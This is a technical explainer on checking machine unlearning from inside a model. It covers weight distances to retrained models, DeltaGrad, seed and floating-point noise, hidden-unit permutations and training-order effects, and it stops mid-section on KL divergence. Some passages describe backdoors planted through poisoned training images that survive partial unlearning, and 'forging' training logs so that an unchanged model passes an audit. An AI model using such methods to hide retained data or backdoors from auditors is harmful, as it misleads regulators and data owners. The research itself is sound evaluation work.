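# White-Box Checks on Machine Unlearning: Parameter Distances, Fisher Information and Model Inversion as Evidence of Forgetting

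## What is a white-box check on unlearning?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. Privacy law prompted most of the early work. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, like similar laws in Canada and California, lets people ask a company to delete their data. In *Machine Unlearning*, a survey of the field, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024) interpret such a request as covering models trained on the data as well as the database that held them. Engineers also want to remove mislabelled, outdated or poisoned examples. A white-box check looks inside the model, at its weights, its gradients or the features its layers compute, to test whether the removal worked, whereas a black-box check uses only the model's outputs.

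Forgetting a whole class and forgetting particular examples require different evidence. Suppose a network has been trained to classify the images in CIFAR-10, a standard public dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training images per class. One request might be to forget cats altogether. Another might be to forget a hundred particular cat pictures, perhaps because their owner has withdrawn them, while the network still recognises cats. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019), an early paper on forgetting in deep networks, attempts both kinds of forgetting on CIFAR-10.

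### Weights, loss and gradient

The network is a chain of layers, and a long list of numbers, the weights, fixes what each layer computes. Training starts from random weights. A loss function gives each image a number that is large when the network scores the right class poorly, and the gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one per weight: how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. At each step the training program draws a small batch of $b$ images, averages their gradients and moves the weights $w$ a little way downhill,

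$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} \nabla_w L(x_i, y_i; w_t),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step, $x_i$ is an image and $y_i$ its class. Every cat picture enters many such steps, and each step changes the point from which all later ones start. That is why nobody can cleanly subtract the cats afterwards.

### Original, unlearned and retrained models

The *original model* is trained on all the images. The images to remove form the *forget set*, and the rest form the *retain set*. An unlearning method edits the original model to produce the *unlearned model*. The *retrained model* is trained from random weights on the retain set alone. Researchers usually treat it as the standard of comparison because no forget-set image can have influenced it.

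Exact unlearning has to produce what retraining would produce. Random starting weights and batch order make every training run come out differently, so for most networks this means a model drawn from the same distribution as retrained models. The simplest way to get one is to retrain. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known shortcut called SISA, which splits the training data into shards, trains a separate network on each and combines their answers. If the hundred cat pictures are all in one shard, only that shard's network needs retraining. A request to forget every cat would mean retraining every network, unless the shards were divided by class. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) builds classifiers from fixed, hand-designed filters followed by steps with exact formulas, so deletion is mostly subtraction from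 stored sums and takes little compute. It matched retraining in all 2,400 requests tested, up to rounding error. However, the classifiers are less accurate, reaching 49% on CIFAR-10 when the guarantee of exact deletion covered every weight.

Approximate unlearning edits the original weights in the hope of landing close to where retraining would have landed. One early method, Amnesiac Machine Learning, logs the weight changes that each batch causes and later subtracts those that involved the forget set, although the other steps had by then already built on them. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the usual formal standard. Write $A(D)$ for the weights that training on data $D$ produces, $S$ for the forget set and $U$ for the weights after unlearning. For every set $R$ of possible weights,

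$$\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U \in R] + \delta,$$

and the same must hold with the two probabilities exchanged. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero the distributions coincide and the unlearning is exact. Small values mean that someone who holds the weights can hardly tell which procedure produced them. Hardly any method for deep networks comes with usable values. The few that bound the leftover information do not scale, as Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, point out, and so the case for an approximate method usually rests on experiments.

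### Why outputs are weak evidence

The easiest way to make the classifier "forget" cats is to delete one row of weights from its last layer. That layer has a row for each class and multiplies it by the features from the layer below to get the class's score. Without the cat row, the network can never output "cat", so its error on cat pictures is 100%, the same as that of a network retrained without cats. The earlier layers don't change. Golatkar and colleagues used this edit as one of their baselines and called it "hiding".

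Bhattacharjee and colleagues stated the trick as a general proposition. They take any network whose outputs look right, such as the retrained model, and widen its hidden layer to add all the features of the original model. The added features connect to the output with weights of zero, so the outputs do not change for any input. Forget-set accuracy, the results of attacks that query the model, and distances to the retrained model's outputs therefore stay the same. Yet a linear probe, a simple classifier that a tester fits to the hidden features, can recover anything it could have recovered from the original model.

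The proposition concerns what outputs can prove, and a network like the one it describes would have to be built deliberately. But the unlearning methods in use do seem to leave a good deal of information behind. In *RULER* (2026), four approximate methods passed the usual output tests and still left statistically significant traces in the internal features. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026), three unlearning procedures brought accuracy on a forgotten CIFAR-10 class to zero, but the class remained easy to recover from the features. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024) changed only the head, the last layers that turn features into a class, in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, and still did well on output tests.

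### Why zero accuracy can be the wrong target

An accuracy of zero is the right result when the request is to forget all cats, but not when it is to forget a hundred of them, because the other 4,900 remain in the retain set and a network trained on those will still recognise most of the hundred. In *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026), a small image network called Swin-Tiny, retrained on CIFAR-10 without its forget set, still classified about 92% of that set correctly, almost the same as its accuracy on ordinary test images. With a different rule for choosing the forget set, the figure was 86%. An unlearned model that failed on all hundred pictures would be easy to distinguish from a retrained one, and the failures would reveal which images the owner wanted hidden. Golatkar and colleagues call this the Streisand effect.

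What an unlearning method has to remove is the extra that training on an example contributed. Triantafillou and colleagues express it with a memorization score that Vitaly Feldman introduced in 2020. For an image $x_i$ with label $y_i$,

$$\mathrm{mem}(x_i) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus \{x_i\})}[f(x_i) = y_i].$$

The first probability is the chance that a network trained with the image predicts its label, and the second is the chance that a network trained without the image does. For an ordinary cat picture the two are nearly equal, and barely changing the model may be the correct response to the request. For a cat picture labelled "truck" the score is close to one, since no network would give that answer without having trained on that image.

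Zero accuracy is also the wrong target when probing inside the network. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to the features of a network retrained without one CIFAR-10 class, and the probes still identified 77% of the images in that class. Features learned for the other nine classes evidently work fairly well for the tenth, so a probe's score means little unless it is compared with the score from a retrained model.

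The retrained model is the right standard only when the forget set contains everything that should be removed. Triantafillou and colleagues would reserve "untraining" for undoing the effect of particular examples, and "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour of which the forget set is a sample. A backdoor experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues shows the difference. A backdoor is a hidden rule, planted through poisoned training images, that makes a network give an answer the attacker chose whenever a trigger pattern appears. When only a tenth of the poisoned images were identified, the attack still worked 76 to 100% of the time after retraining on everything else, because the other nine tenths were still in the data. An unlearned model that matched this retrained model would also have kept the backdoor.

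### Membership inference and relearning

Membership inference means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data. Hayes and colleagues set it up for unlearning as a game. A referee trains a network, picks a forget set and runs the unlearning method. The referee then tosses a coin to decide whether to give an attacker an image from the forget set or one the network never trained on, and the attacker has to say which it is. To prepare, the attacker can train "shadow models", which are networks trained the same way on data the attacker chooses, and study how they respond to images inside and outside their training data. If unlearned and retrained models follow the same distribution, no attacker can do better than chance.

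However, an attack may fail only because it was poor. Many evaluations apply one decision rule to all images, although a confidence of 90% can be suspiciously high for an odd picture and normal for a typical one. When Hayes and colleagues fitted a separate rule to each example, on a CIFAR-10 classifier and on a language model, much of the apparent privacy disappeared. Membership inference suits the request to forget the hundred withdrawn pictures better than the request to forget all cats, because a network can show no sign of having trained on these particular cats and still recognize cats. Gao and colleagues leave membership inference out of their study of class forgetting for this reason.

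Relearning tests train the unlearned model a little more. The tester counts how many passes through the forget set the model needs before its loss falls to a fixed level, and compares that count with a retrained model's. Fast recovery suggests that the information was still in the model. Golatkar and colleagues tried two baselines, one that raised the loss on the forget set and one that trained on random labels, that did well when judged by error but relearned the forget set very quickly. In the backdoor experiment, an edit to the last layer cut the attack's success on CIFAR-10 to between 1.5 and 7.8%, but the trigger worked again after one to ten training steps.

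Further training can restore an unlearned model's accuracy on the forget set without using any of that data. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained unlearned image classifiers further on the retain set alone, and accuracy on the forget set rose from around 50% to nearly 100%. They report that a retrained model given the same treatment stayed at 50%, so the ordinary benefit of extra training cannot explain the rise.

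Jeon and colleagues count relearning time among the black-box measures because the result comes from the model's outputs. But the test also requires changing the weights, which a customer who can only send images to a company's server cannot do.

### Three claims that a check might support

"The model has forgotten" can mean several things, and white-box measures differ in which of them they bear on.

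*Equivalence to retraining* is the claim that the weights could have come from training on the retain set alone. It is the claim closest to the formal definition, but for a single set of weights it is weaker than it sounds. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) note that a training step depends only on the average gradient of its batch. Someone with the log of the original training run can therefore look for a substitute for each batch that contained a forget-set image, using a batch with no such images and almost the same average gradient. They call this forging, and showed it to be feasible on standard models and datasets. The original model, unchanged, then "could have come from" data without the forget set. Thudi and colleagues conclude that only the procedure can count as unlearning, and that verifying it requires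 an audit of whether the procedure was carried out, not an inspection of the final weights. That conclusion seems too strong for definitions that compare whole distributions, since forging shows one carefully selected path to the weights and does not show that ordinary retraining would reach them with similar probability. It does apply to any check that compares one unlearned network with one retrained network.

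An unlearned model holds *no readable information* about the forget set if nobody can extract from its weights anything about that set beyond what the retain set already reveals. For example, Golatkar and colleagues remark that anyone who knows the training data are faces can guess that the deleted images show two eyes. The claim covers every possible way of reading the weights, but a tester can try only a few. A method that extracts more from the unlearned model than from retrained ones refutes the claim, while a failed attempt shows little about other methods. The claim also applies only when the unlearned model is examined on its own. Even exact deletion offers little protection against someone who kept a copy of the original model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues could identify deleted records almost perfectly by comparing small classifiers before and after a deletion.

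*Resistance to relearning* means that a little further training does not restore the lost ability, or restores it no faster than a retrained model would acquire it. This matters most when the weights are public and anyone can train them further.

If unlearned and retrained models follow the same distribution, the other two claims also hold, in the sense that the unlearned model reveals no more and relearns no faster than a retrained one. But the other two claims do not imply the first. Setting every weight to the same constant, for example, removes all information about cats, but it also removes everything else, so the result is nothing like a retrained classifier. Slow relearning is similarly ambiguous, because a method that damages the network badly enough will make any task slow to learn.

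White-box measures fall into six families. Three terms in the table need explaining. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and is zero only when they are the same. Linear mode connectivity means that the loss stays low all along the straight line between two sets of weights. Model inversion is an attempt to produce an image that resembles the training data by adjusting an image until the network assigns it to a chosen class.

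| Family of measures | Inputs | Needs a retrained model? | Claim it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to retrained weights (verification error) | Weights of the unlearned and retrained models | Yes, preferably several | Equivalence to retraining |
| KL divergence between weight distributions | Weights from many runs of unlearning and of retraining, or an approximation to their distributions | Yes, for a direct estimate | Equivalence to retraining; no readable information |
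| Distance from the original weights, and linear mode connectivity | Weights of the original and unlearned models; for connectivity, also the loss along the line between them | No | Resistance to relearning |
| Fisher information on the forget set | Squared gradients of the log-likelihood, averaged over the forget set and summed over the weights | No, though its value helps in judging the result | No readable information |
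| Model inversion | Gradients of a class score with respect to the image | No, though its reconstructions serve as a comparison | No readable information |
| Internal features (probes, mutual information) | Features from one or more layers for forget-set and retain-set images | Usually; some versions do without | No readable information; indirectly, resistance to relearning |

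## Does closeness to a retrained model's weights show forgetting?

The most direct way to compare an unlearned model with a retrained one is to subtract their weights. Write $w_u$ for the list of all the weights in the unlearned model and $w_r$ for the same list in a model retrained without the forget set. The verification error is the Euclidean distance between the two lists:

$$v = \lVert w_u - w_r\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (w_{u,i}-w_{r,i})^2}.$$

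A tester can also compute the distance layer by layer. If $v_\ell$ is the distance for layer $\ell$, then $v^2=\sum_\ell v_\ell^2$, and the separate values show where the difference lies. For instance, deleting the cat row from the last layer leaves $v_\ell$ unchanged in every earlier layer. Layers with many or large weights dominate the total, so it helps to divide each $v_\ell$ by the Euclidean norm of the retrained layer's weights.

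A distance of zero would mean that the two models are the same network. A distance above zero is hard to interpret without knowing what other models lie at the same distance. For example, ResNet-18, a standard image network, has about 11 million weights, and if each were off by 0.001, the verification error would be about 3.3, which alone doesn't show whether the two models are close.

### DeltaGrad

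Wu, Dobriban and Davidson (2020), in *DeltaGrad*, used the distance to a retrained model's weights to check a fast substitute for retraining. Most of their models were logistic regressions, which have no hidden layers. With a penalty on large weights, the loss of such a model has a single lowest point. Every training run moves toward that point, so there is one set of weights to compare against.

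Suppose an engineer trained on $n$ examples and must now remove a set $R$ of $r$ examples. With $F$ for the average loss over all $n$ examples and $F_i$ for the loss on example $i$, each step of retraining is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{n-r}\Big[\,n\nabla F(w_t) - \sum_{i\in R}\nabla F_i(w_t)\Big].$$

The sum over $R$ has few terms, so it is quick to compute. The gradient over all $n$ examples takes much more computation, so DeltaGrad estimates it from a log of the original training. It starts from the gradient recorded at the same step and corrects it for the gap between the old and new weights, using an estimate of the loss's curvature. To keep errors from building up, it computes the full gradient exactly during the first steps and at regular intervals afterwards.

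On four datasets, with up to 1% of the examples removed, DeltaGrad's weights ended less than 0.0001 from the retrained ones. With hardly anything removed, the gap was around $10^{-6}$ or smaller. The original model was at least ten times further away, and the method ran up to 6.5 times faster than retraining. In another test 100 examples left the data one at a time, and the model had to be updated after each:

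| Dataset | Original model to retrained model | DeltaGrad to retrained model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | $5.0\times10^{-3}$ | $1.4\times10^{-4}$ | 36 |
| covtype (forest types) | $7.0\times10^{-3}$ | $2.0\times10^{-5}$ | 350 |
| HIGGS (simulated physics data) | $2.5\times10^{-5}$ | $1.7\times10^{-6}$ | 15 |
| RCV1 (news texts) | $1.2\times10^{-2}$ | $3.5\times10^{-6}$ | 3,400 |

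DeltaGrad and full retraining had the same test accuracy on all four datasets, so measuring distance revealed differences that accuracy did not. Interpreting DeltaGrad's distances also requires the original model's distances as a baseline. On HIGGS, the original model, with no data removed, was about as close to its retrained counterpart as DeltaGrad was on covtype. A fixed threshold could not distinguish these two cases, but the ratio of DeltaGrad's distance to the original model's on the same dataset can.

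Wu and colleagues also proved that if the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped in every direction) and the removed fraction $r/n$ is small, DeltaGrad's distance from the retrained weights shrinks faster than $r/n$, while the original model's distance shrinks only in proportion to $r/n$. They tried a variant on a network with one hidden layer of 300 units, where the theorem does not apply. The distance stayed fairly small, but the speed-up fell to about 1.4 times.

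### The case for distance as a master measure

Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, argued for using verification error on deep networks too. Researchers at the time judged unlearning by several measures that nobody could compare. The paper argued that a small verification error guarantees good values on a large class of the other measures.

The proof pictures training as follows. Every run starts from the same weights $w_0$. For a given order of the examples, training ends at a definite point, blurred a little by noise in the computer's arithmetic, so the possible final weights form a small cloud. Retraining in the same order without the forgotten example gives a cloud of the same shape in a slightly different place. An unlearning method moves the first cloud towards the second, and the verification error for that order is the gap that remains. If the density of a cloud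 changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, a gap of size $v$ can change the density at any point by at most $Lv$. Averaging over all possible orders gives, for every $w$,

$$\lvert p_u(w) - p_r(w)\rvert \le L\,\bar v,$$

where $p_u$ and $p_r$ are the densities of unlearned and retrained weights and $\bar v$ is the average verification error.

The analysis assumes that all runs share their starting weights, that the batch size is one, and that the noise stays the same when retraining skips one step per pass through the data. It also assumes that the unlearning update depends only on the starting weights and the order of the examples. This last assumption excludes Amnesiac Machine Learning, which subtracts updates computed at intermediate points of training. Thudi and colleagues acknowledge that their bound does not cover that method.

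The bound is also weaker than it looks. The formal definition of unlearning concerns the probability that the weights land in a region, and tiny differences in density can add up to a large difference in probability over a region with millions of dimensions. The constant $L$ is also very large, because a weight distribution that is narrow in millions of directions has an extremely high and steep peak. The theorem gives a reason to prefer a smaller distance, but it doesn't give a usable estimate of how much information remains.

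For a given network and a finite set of inputs, the unlearned model's outputs approach the retrained model's as the verification error $v$, the distance between their weights, goes to zero. Membership inference showed no such link. Thudi and colleagues trained 27 sets of original, unlearned and retrained models under different settings, and compared the verification error with a score for how confidently an attacker could say the forgotten example had been in the training data. The correlation was −0.29 on CIFAR-10 and −0.02 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

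### Unlearning error: a proxy without retraining

Computing $v$ requires a retrained model, and anyone who has one could simply use it. Thudi and colleagues therefore looked for an estimate that avoids retraining. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on batch $i$, and $H_i$ the Hessian, the table of how each slope changes as each weight moves, both taken at the starting weights $w_0$. The first step of training is $w_1 = w_0 - \eta g_0$. The second uses a gradient at $w_1$, which a Taylor expansion approximates as $g_1 + H_1(w_1-w_0) = g_1 - \eta H_1 g_0$. So

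$$w_2 \approx w_0 - \eta\,(g_0+g_1) + \eta^2 H_1 g_0 .$$

Continuing in this way for $t$ steps, and dropping terms with higher powers of $\eta$, gives

$$w_t \approx w_0 - \eta\sum_{i=0}^{t-1} g_i + \eta^2\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} H_i\sum_{j<i} g_j .$$

The first sum is easy to correct. Each example adds its own gradients to the sum, whatever the order, so adding them back to the weights removes the example's contribution. With $m$ passes through the data and batches of size $b$, this means adding $\eta m/b$ times the example's gradient at $w_0$. This method, called "single gradient unlearning", requires one gradient computation.

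The double sum is where the history of training comes in, because it multiplies each batch's curvature by the gradients of all the batches before it. Removing one example from it would take about as much computation as training again when the batch size is one. Thudi and colleagues leave it in place and estimate its size. They replace the inner sum by a proportional share of the total movement $w_t-w_0$, and measure the curvature by $\sigma_{\text{avg}}$, the average over steps of the Hessian's largest singular value. The result is the unlearning error,

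$$e = \eta^2\,\sigma_{\text{avg}}\,\frac{\lVert w_t-w_0\rVert_2}{t}\cdot\frac{t(t-1)}{2}.$$

The formula seems to have one factor of $\eta$ too many, because the movement already contains one. With a fixed learning rate, the extra factor rescales every value equally and doesn't change correlations. Longer training, sharper curvature and larger movement all increase $e$. If the loss had no curvature, $e$ would be zero and adding back the gradients would be enough.

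To test whether $e$ tracks $v$, they trained one copy of a checkpoint on a sequence of batches and another copy on the same sequence without its first batch. The second copy served as the retrained model. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the correlation between $e$ and $v$ as the number of training steps varied was 0.93 from a fresh start and 0.97 from a late checkpoint. Across 160 combinations of network, batch size and other settings, it was 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and 0.88 on CIFAR-100. When they used Amnesiac Machine Learning instead of their own method, it was 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and 0.81 on CIFAR-100.

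These correlations are strong, but the formula contains neither the unlearned weights nor the forget set. An engineer can compute $e$ before unlearning anything, and would get the same value after skipping the unlearning altogether. The value predicts how far from the retrained weights a low-compute unlearning method will end up under a given training set-up, but it cannot test whether a particular model has forgotten.

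Changing how a model is trained can also reduce the distance. Thudi and colleagues added a penalty on the spread of the network's output scores, which keeps the weights closer to their starting values. For DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify film reviews, one setting cut the verification error from 4.35 to 0.57 with almost no loss of accuracy. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the strongest penalty cut the unlearning error from 132 to 11.5, but accuracy fell from 77% to 35%. A network whose weights have hardly changed is easy to bring close to a retrained one, partly because it has learned so little. Thudi and colleagues write that, even with both measures, there is no scale for how much reduction is enough.

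### Seeds and floating-point noise

All the results above compare runs that share a starting point or a single lowest point of the loss, but ordinary retraining of a deep network has neither. The seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training, sets the initial weights and batch order, and two runs with different seeds end with weights that are far apart even on identical data.

Suppose the unlearned and retrained models come from independent runs. Let $\mu_u$ and $\mu_r$ be their average weights over many seeds, and $s_u^2$ and $s_r^2$ the average squared distance of a single run from its own average. Then

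$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert w_u-w_r\rVert_2^2 = \lVert\mu_u-\mu_r\rVert_2^2 + s_u^2 + s_r^2 .$$

Only the first term relates to unlearning. A perfect method would make it zero but still score $\sqrt{2}\,s_r$, the typical distance between two retrained models. If removing the forget set shifts the average weights by much less than the spread between seeds, the original model, with nothing removed, would score only slightly more, and a tester could not tell perfect unlearning from none.

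Fixing the seed does not always stop training runs from diverging. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a network on CIFAR-10 with the same batches and fully deterministic arithmetic, altering one copy slightly either at the start or later in training. Altering a single weight at the very start was enough to make the runs diverge. Their solutions were separated by a loss barrier, meaning that the loss rises along the straight line between them. The same changes made 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect, and the network grew steadily more stable after that.

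Every training example normally appears in the first pass through the data, so leaving out a forget-set image changes a batch very early, close to the period when small changes matter most. A tester who retrains from scratch with the same seed may still find a large distance between the weights, and much of it will come from the instability of training rather than from what the network learned from the image.

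Even identical training runs can end with different weights, because graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order and the order affects rounding. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports that changing one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows led to a substantially different final model. Changes this small caused about as much variation as any other source of randomness.

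Large language models behave the same way. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.110 between the final weights of two training runs with the same seed, code and settings, against 0.0004 for runs with different seeds. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. If the weight vectors have equal length, the rerun ended about 94% as far from the first run as an unrelated run would.

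The choice of original model adds its own noise. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained ResNet-18 with 75 different seeds and ran each unlearning method ten times on every resulting model. They measured accuracy and not weight distance, but their calculation holds for any score. With $I$ original models and $J$ unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average score is

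$$\frac{1}{I}\Big(\sigma^2_{\text{train}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\Big),$$

so repeating the unlearning on one original model can never average out $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}$. For one deterministic method, SSD, the variance in forget-set accuracy when removing a whole class came to a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, all of it from the training seed. A verification error from one original model and one retrained model has the same weakness at both ends.

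### Swapping hidden units

Two networks can also be far apart in weights and compute exactly the same function. Take a network with one input $x$, two hidden units and one output. The input weights are 3 and −1, the output weights are 1 and 2, and each unit applies a function $\phi$ to its input:

$$f(x) = 1\cdot\phi(3x) + 2\cdot\phi(-x).$$

Now swap the two units, so that the input weights read −1 and 3 and the output weights 2 and 1. The sum is the same with its terms in the other order, and every output is unchanged. But the lists $(3,-1,1,2)$ and $(-1,3,2,1)$ differ by $(4,-4,-1,1)$, so the distance is

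$$\sqrt{16+16+1+1} = \sqrt{34} \approx 5.83 .$$

The distance is 5.66 for the input weights and 1.41 for the output weights. Setting all four weights to zero would destroy the network, but the zeroed network would be only $\sqrt{15}\approx3.87$ from the original, closer than the exactly equivalent network is.

The units in a 500-unit layer can be arranged in 500 factorial orders without changing what the model computes, and nothing makes separate training runs settle on the same order. Thudi and colleagues themselves give this permutation symmetry as a counterexample, and it explains why a large verification error does not show that two models behave differently.

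Reordering one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible before subtracting the weights does not seem to solve the problem. Kwok and colleagues tried this on their diverged runs and found that it did not lower the loss barriers between them. They add that such matching generally does little to reduce the distance. The matching algorithms may miss the best ordering, but the networks' internal features also differed, which suggests that the runs had learned somewhat different functions.

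### Close weights, different behaviour

So far the errors have been in one direction, with distances too large for models that may be perfectly well unlearned. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, proved that small distances can mislead as well. Their theorem concerns fully connected linear networks, which have layers of weights but no nonlinear function between them. It says that for some data distribution, and for tolerances $\epsilon$ and $\alpha$ as small as one likes, there are two such networks with weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ for which

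$$\lVert W_1-W_2\rVert \le \epsilon, \qquad R(W_1)\le R(W_2)+\alpha,$$

$$R_{\text{adv}}(W_1)\ge R_{\text{adv}}(W_2)+1-2\alpha, \qquad \Gamma(W_1)=\Gamma(W_2)-1 .$$

Here $R$ is the ordinary test error, $R_{\text{adv}}$ is the error rate when an attacker can slightly alter each input to fool the network, and $\Gamma$ is unfairness, the gap in accuracy between groups. Both $R_{\text{adv}}$ and $\Gamma$ range from 0 to 1, so networks with nearly the same weights and test error can be almost as different as possible in robustness and completely different in fairness.

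This is compatible with the claim that outputs converge as the distance goes to zero, because that claim concerns one fixed network, whereas the theorem allows a new pair of networks for every $\epsilon$. Rescaling the weights can produce such pairs. Multiplying all the weights of a linear classifier by 0.001 leaves its decisions unchanged, since only the sign of the score matters. Shrinking two classifiers that disagree can therefore bring their weights arbitrarily close together while they still disagree.

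The theorem proves only that such pairs exist, not that training commonly produces them. It still matters for unlearning, because mislabelled or biased examples may damage robustness or fairness without affecting test error much. An engineer who removes those examples wants the damage undone, and a small verification error and good test accuracy cannot guarantee that it has been.

Goel and colleagues add that closeness is not necessary for unlearning either, since a network with random weights contains no information about the forget set, whatever its distance from the retrained model. They also point out that distances cannot be compared between architectures, or between networks trained with different amounts of weight decay, the penalty that keeps weights small.

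### When training order matters

There may also be no single retrained model to serve as the target for unlearning. Language models are trained in stages, for example on general text first, then instructions, then refusals of dangerous requests, and the order affects the weights. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, asked whether an unlearning method without information about the order can reach the same retrained target whatever order was used. They studied "local" methods, which use only gradients on the forget set. Their test compares predictions rather than weights, so it is easier to pass than a test that requires zero distance between weights.

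The theorem concerns linear regression with more weights than data. One model trains on dataset A and then B, the other on B and then A, and each stage penalises movement away from where the last stage ended. Both then unlearn the same $k$ examples, with inputs $X$ and targets $y$, by gradient ascent, which raises the squared loss on them:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \tfrac{2\eta}{k}X^\top(X\theta_{t-1}-y).$$

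Subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels $y$. If $\Delta_t$ is the difference between their weights after $t$ steps, then

$$\Delta_t = (I+M)^t\,\Delta_0, \qquad M=\tfrac{2\eta}{k}X^\top X .$$

Multiplying by $I+M$ stretches differences in weights along the directions that the forget-set inputs span and leaves differences orthogonal to those inputs unchanged. The gap in weights therefore cannot close, and Yu and colleagues show that the gap in test predictions eventually grows exponentially. If it grew by 10% per step, it would be more than a hundred times larger after 50 steps. Once the two models are far enough apart, they cannot both be near the same retrained model.

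Gradient ascent would still fail in the long run if each training history had its own target, retrained in the same order without the forget set, because the two targets stay fixed while the unlearned models keep moving apart. Separate targets could make a difference over a few steps, which is the case that matters in practice because prolonged gradient ascent ruins a model anyway.

The experiments cover this early period. Yu and colleagues trained five Llama and Qwen language models, with between 1 and 14 billion weights, on four datasets in sequence: instructions, facts about fictitious authors, mathematics, and refusals of unsafe questions. They varied whether the refusals came first, second, third or last. Then they made the models unlearn the refusals with gradient ascent or one of two gentler related methods, NPO and SimNPO.

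Models with different training histories diverged within a few steps, including some whose predictions had been nearly the same beforehand. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal by 14.9 when the model had learned the refusals first and by only 2.9 when it had learned them last. In thirteen of the fifteen combinations of model and method, forgetting was slowest when the refusals were learned last. Both exceptions were Qwen models unlearned with SimNPO. The effect of unlearning on mathematics scores also varied with the training order, by more than 20% in the larger models.

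Training order also affected whether the forgetting extended to a paraphrase. In a smaller experiment with six training orders, the researchers unlearned one wording of an unsafe answer. In four of the orders, only that wording became less likely, and in the other two, a paraphrase did as well.

The result does not cover methods that also use the retain set, prepare for unlearning during training, or come with a formal certificate. Yu and colleagues describe an impossibility triangle, in which an unlearning method for models trained in stages can have at most two of three properties: it works without knowing the training order, it uses only forget-set gradients, and it is equivalent to retraining. Verification error, measured as the distance from one retrained model, may therefore depend on a training order that the tester has no record of.

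### The same weights from different data

Even a verification error of exactly zero would not prove deletion, because different datasets can lead to the same weights, as Thudi and colleagues argued in their work on forging. In the simplest case, a dataset contains identical pictures from two owners, one of whom asks for deletion. Training with either copy could produce the same model, and its weights would not show whose picture was used.

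They compare training to building a castle from Lego blocks borrowed from friends. If two friends lent the same kind of block, no one can tell from the finished castle whose block is in the wall.

This matters most when the company that holds the model also runs the check. A regulator who receives a small verification error has to trust that the company trained the reference model without the forget set, because the regulator can't tell from the reference model's weights whether it did. It matters less when an honest engineer uses the distance to compare two unlearning methods, since the engineer knows how the reference model was trained.

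### Where the distance remains useful

Several of these problems disappear when the loss is strongly convex, as in the logistic regressions in DeltaGrad. The loss then has a single minimum, so the seed and training order don't affect the final weights once training has converged. Logistic regression also has no hidden units to swap.

In deep networks, a shared starting point removes much of the noise. *Unmerge* (2026), which studies a method that unlearns by adding and subtracting weight changes, includes one set-up that retrains from a fixed, already trained checkpoint with the data in a fixed order. Retraining is then deterministic, so every repetition has the same reference model. Starting from a trained checkpoint also avoids the most unstable part of training. Kwok and colleagues found that pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones, although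 longer pre-training made them less stable for some language tasks. This comparison can only test forgetting of data introduced after the checkpoint, because the reference model was also trained on any data used in pre-training.

The distance is well suited to small deletions because the approximations behind DeltaGrad and single gradient unlearning work best when little changes. But the original model is then also close to the retrained one, so a small $v$ does not by itself show that the method worked. It should be compared with the original model's distance from the same retrained model and, for a deep network, with the distances between several retrained models. If the unlearned model is much closer than the original and within the spread of the retrained models, the method has at least moved the weights in the right direction. Golatkar and colleagues extend the idea of a spread by comparing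 whole distributions of weights using KL divergence.

For convex models, a proven bound on the distance can yield a formal guarantee of forgetting. Wu and colleagues bound the gap between DeltaGrad's result and true retraining, then add random noise to every weight in proportion to that bound, so that someone who sees the weights can hardly tell which procedure produced them. A smaller bound requires less noise, which lowers accuracy less. Their formula for the bound relies on strong convexity, which deep networks do not have.

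## What does the KL divergence between weight distributions measure?

Retraining a deep network with a new seed changes its weights a lot, so a single large verification error could come from failed unlearning or from the change of seed alone. Golatkar and colleagues therefore compare distributions of weights instead of single networks. Suppose an engineer trains a network on all the data and then unlearns the cats, and does this a thousand times with a new seed each time. The final weights form a cloud of a thousand points, and retraining a thousand times without the cats forms a second cloud. If the unlearning is perfect, the two clouds coincide, however widely they spread, and nobody can tell from a single set of weights which cloud it came from.

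The KL divergence measures how far apart two such clouds are. With $p$ for the distribution of unlearned weights and $q$ for the distribution of retrained weights,

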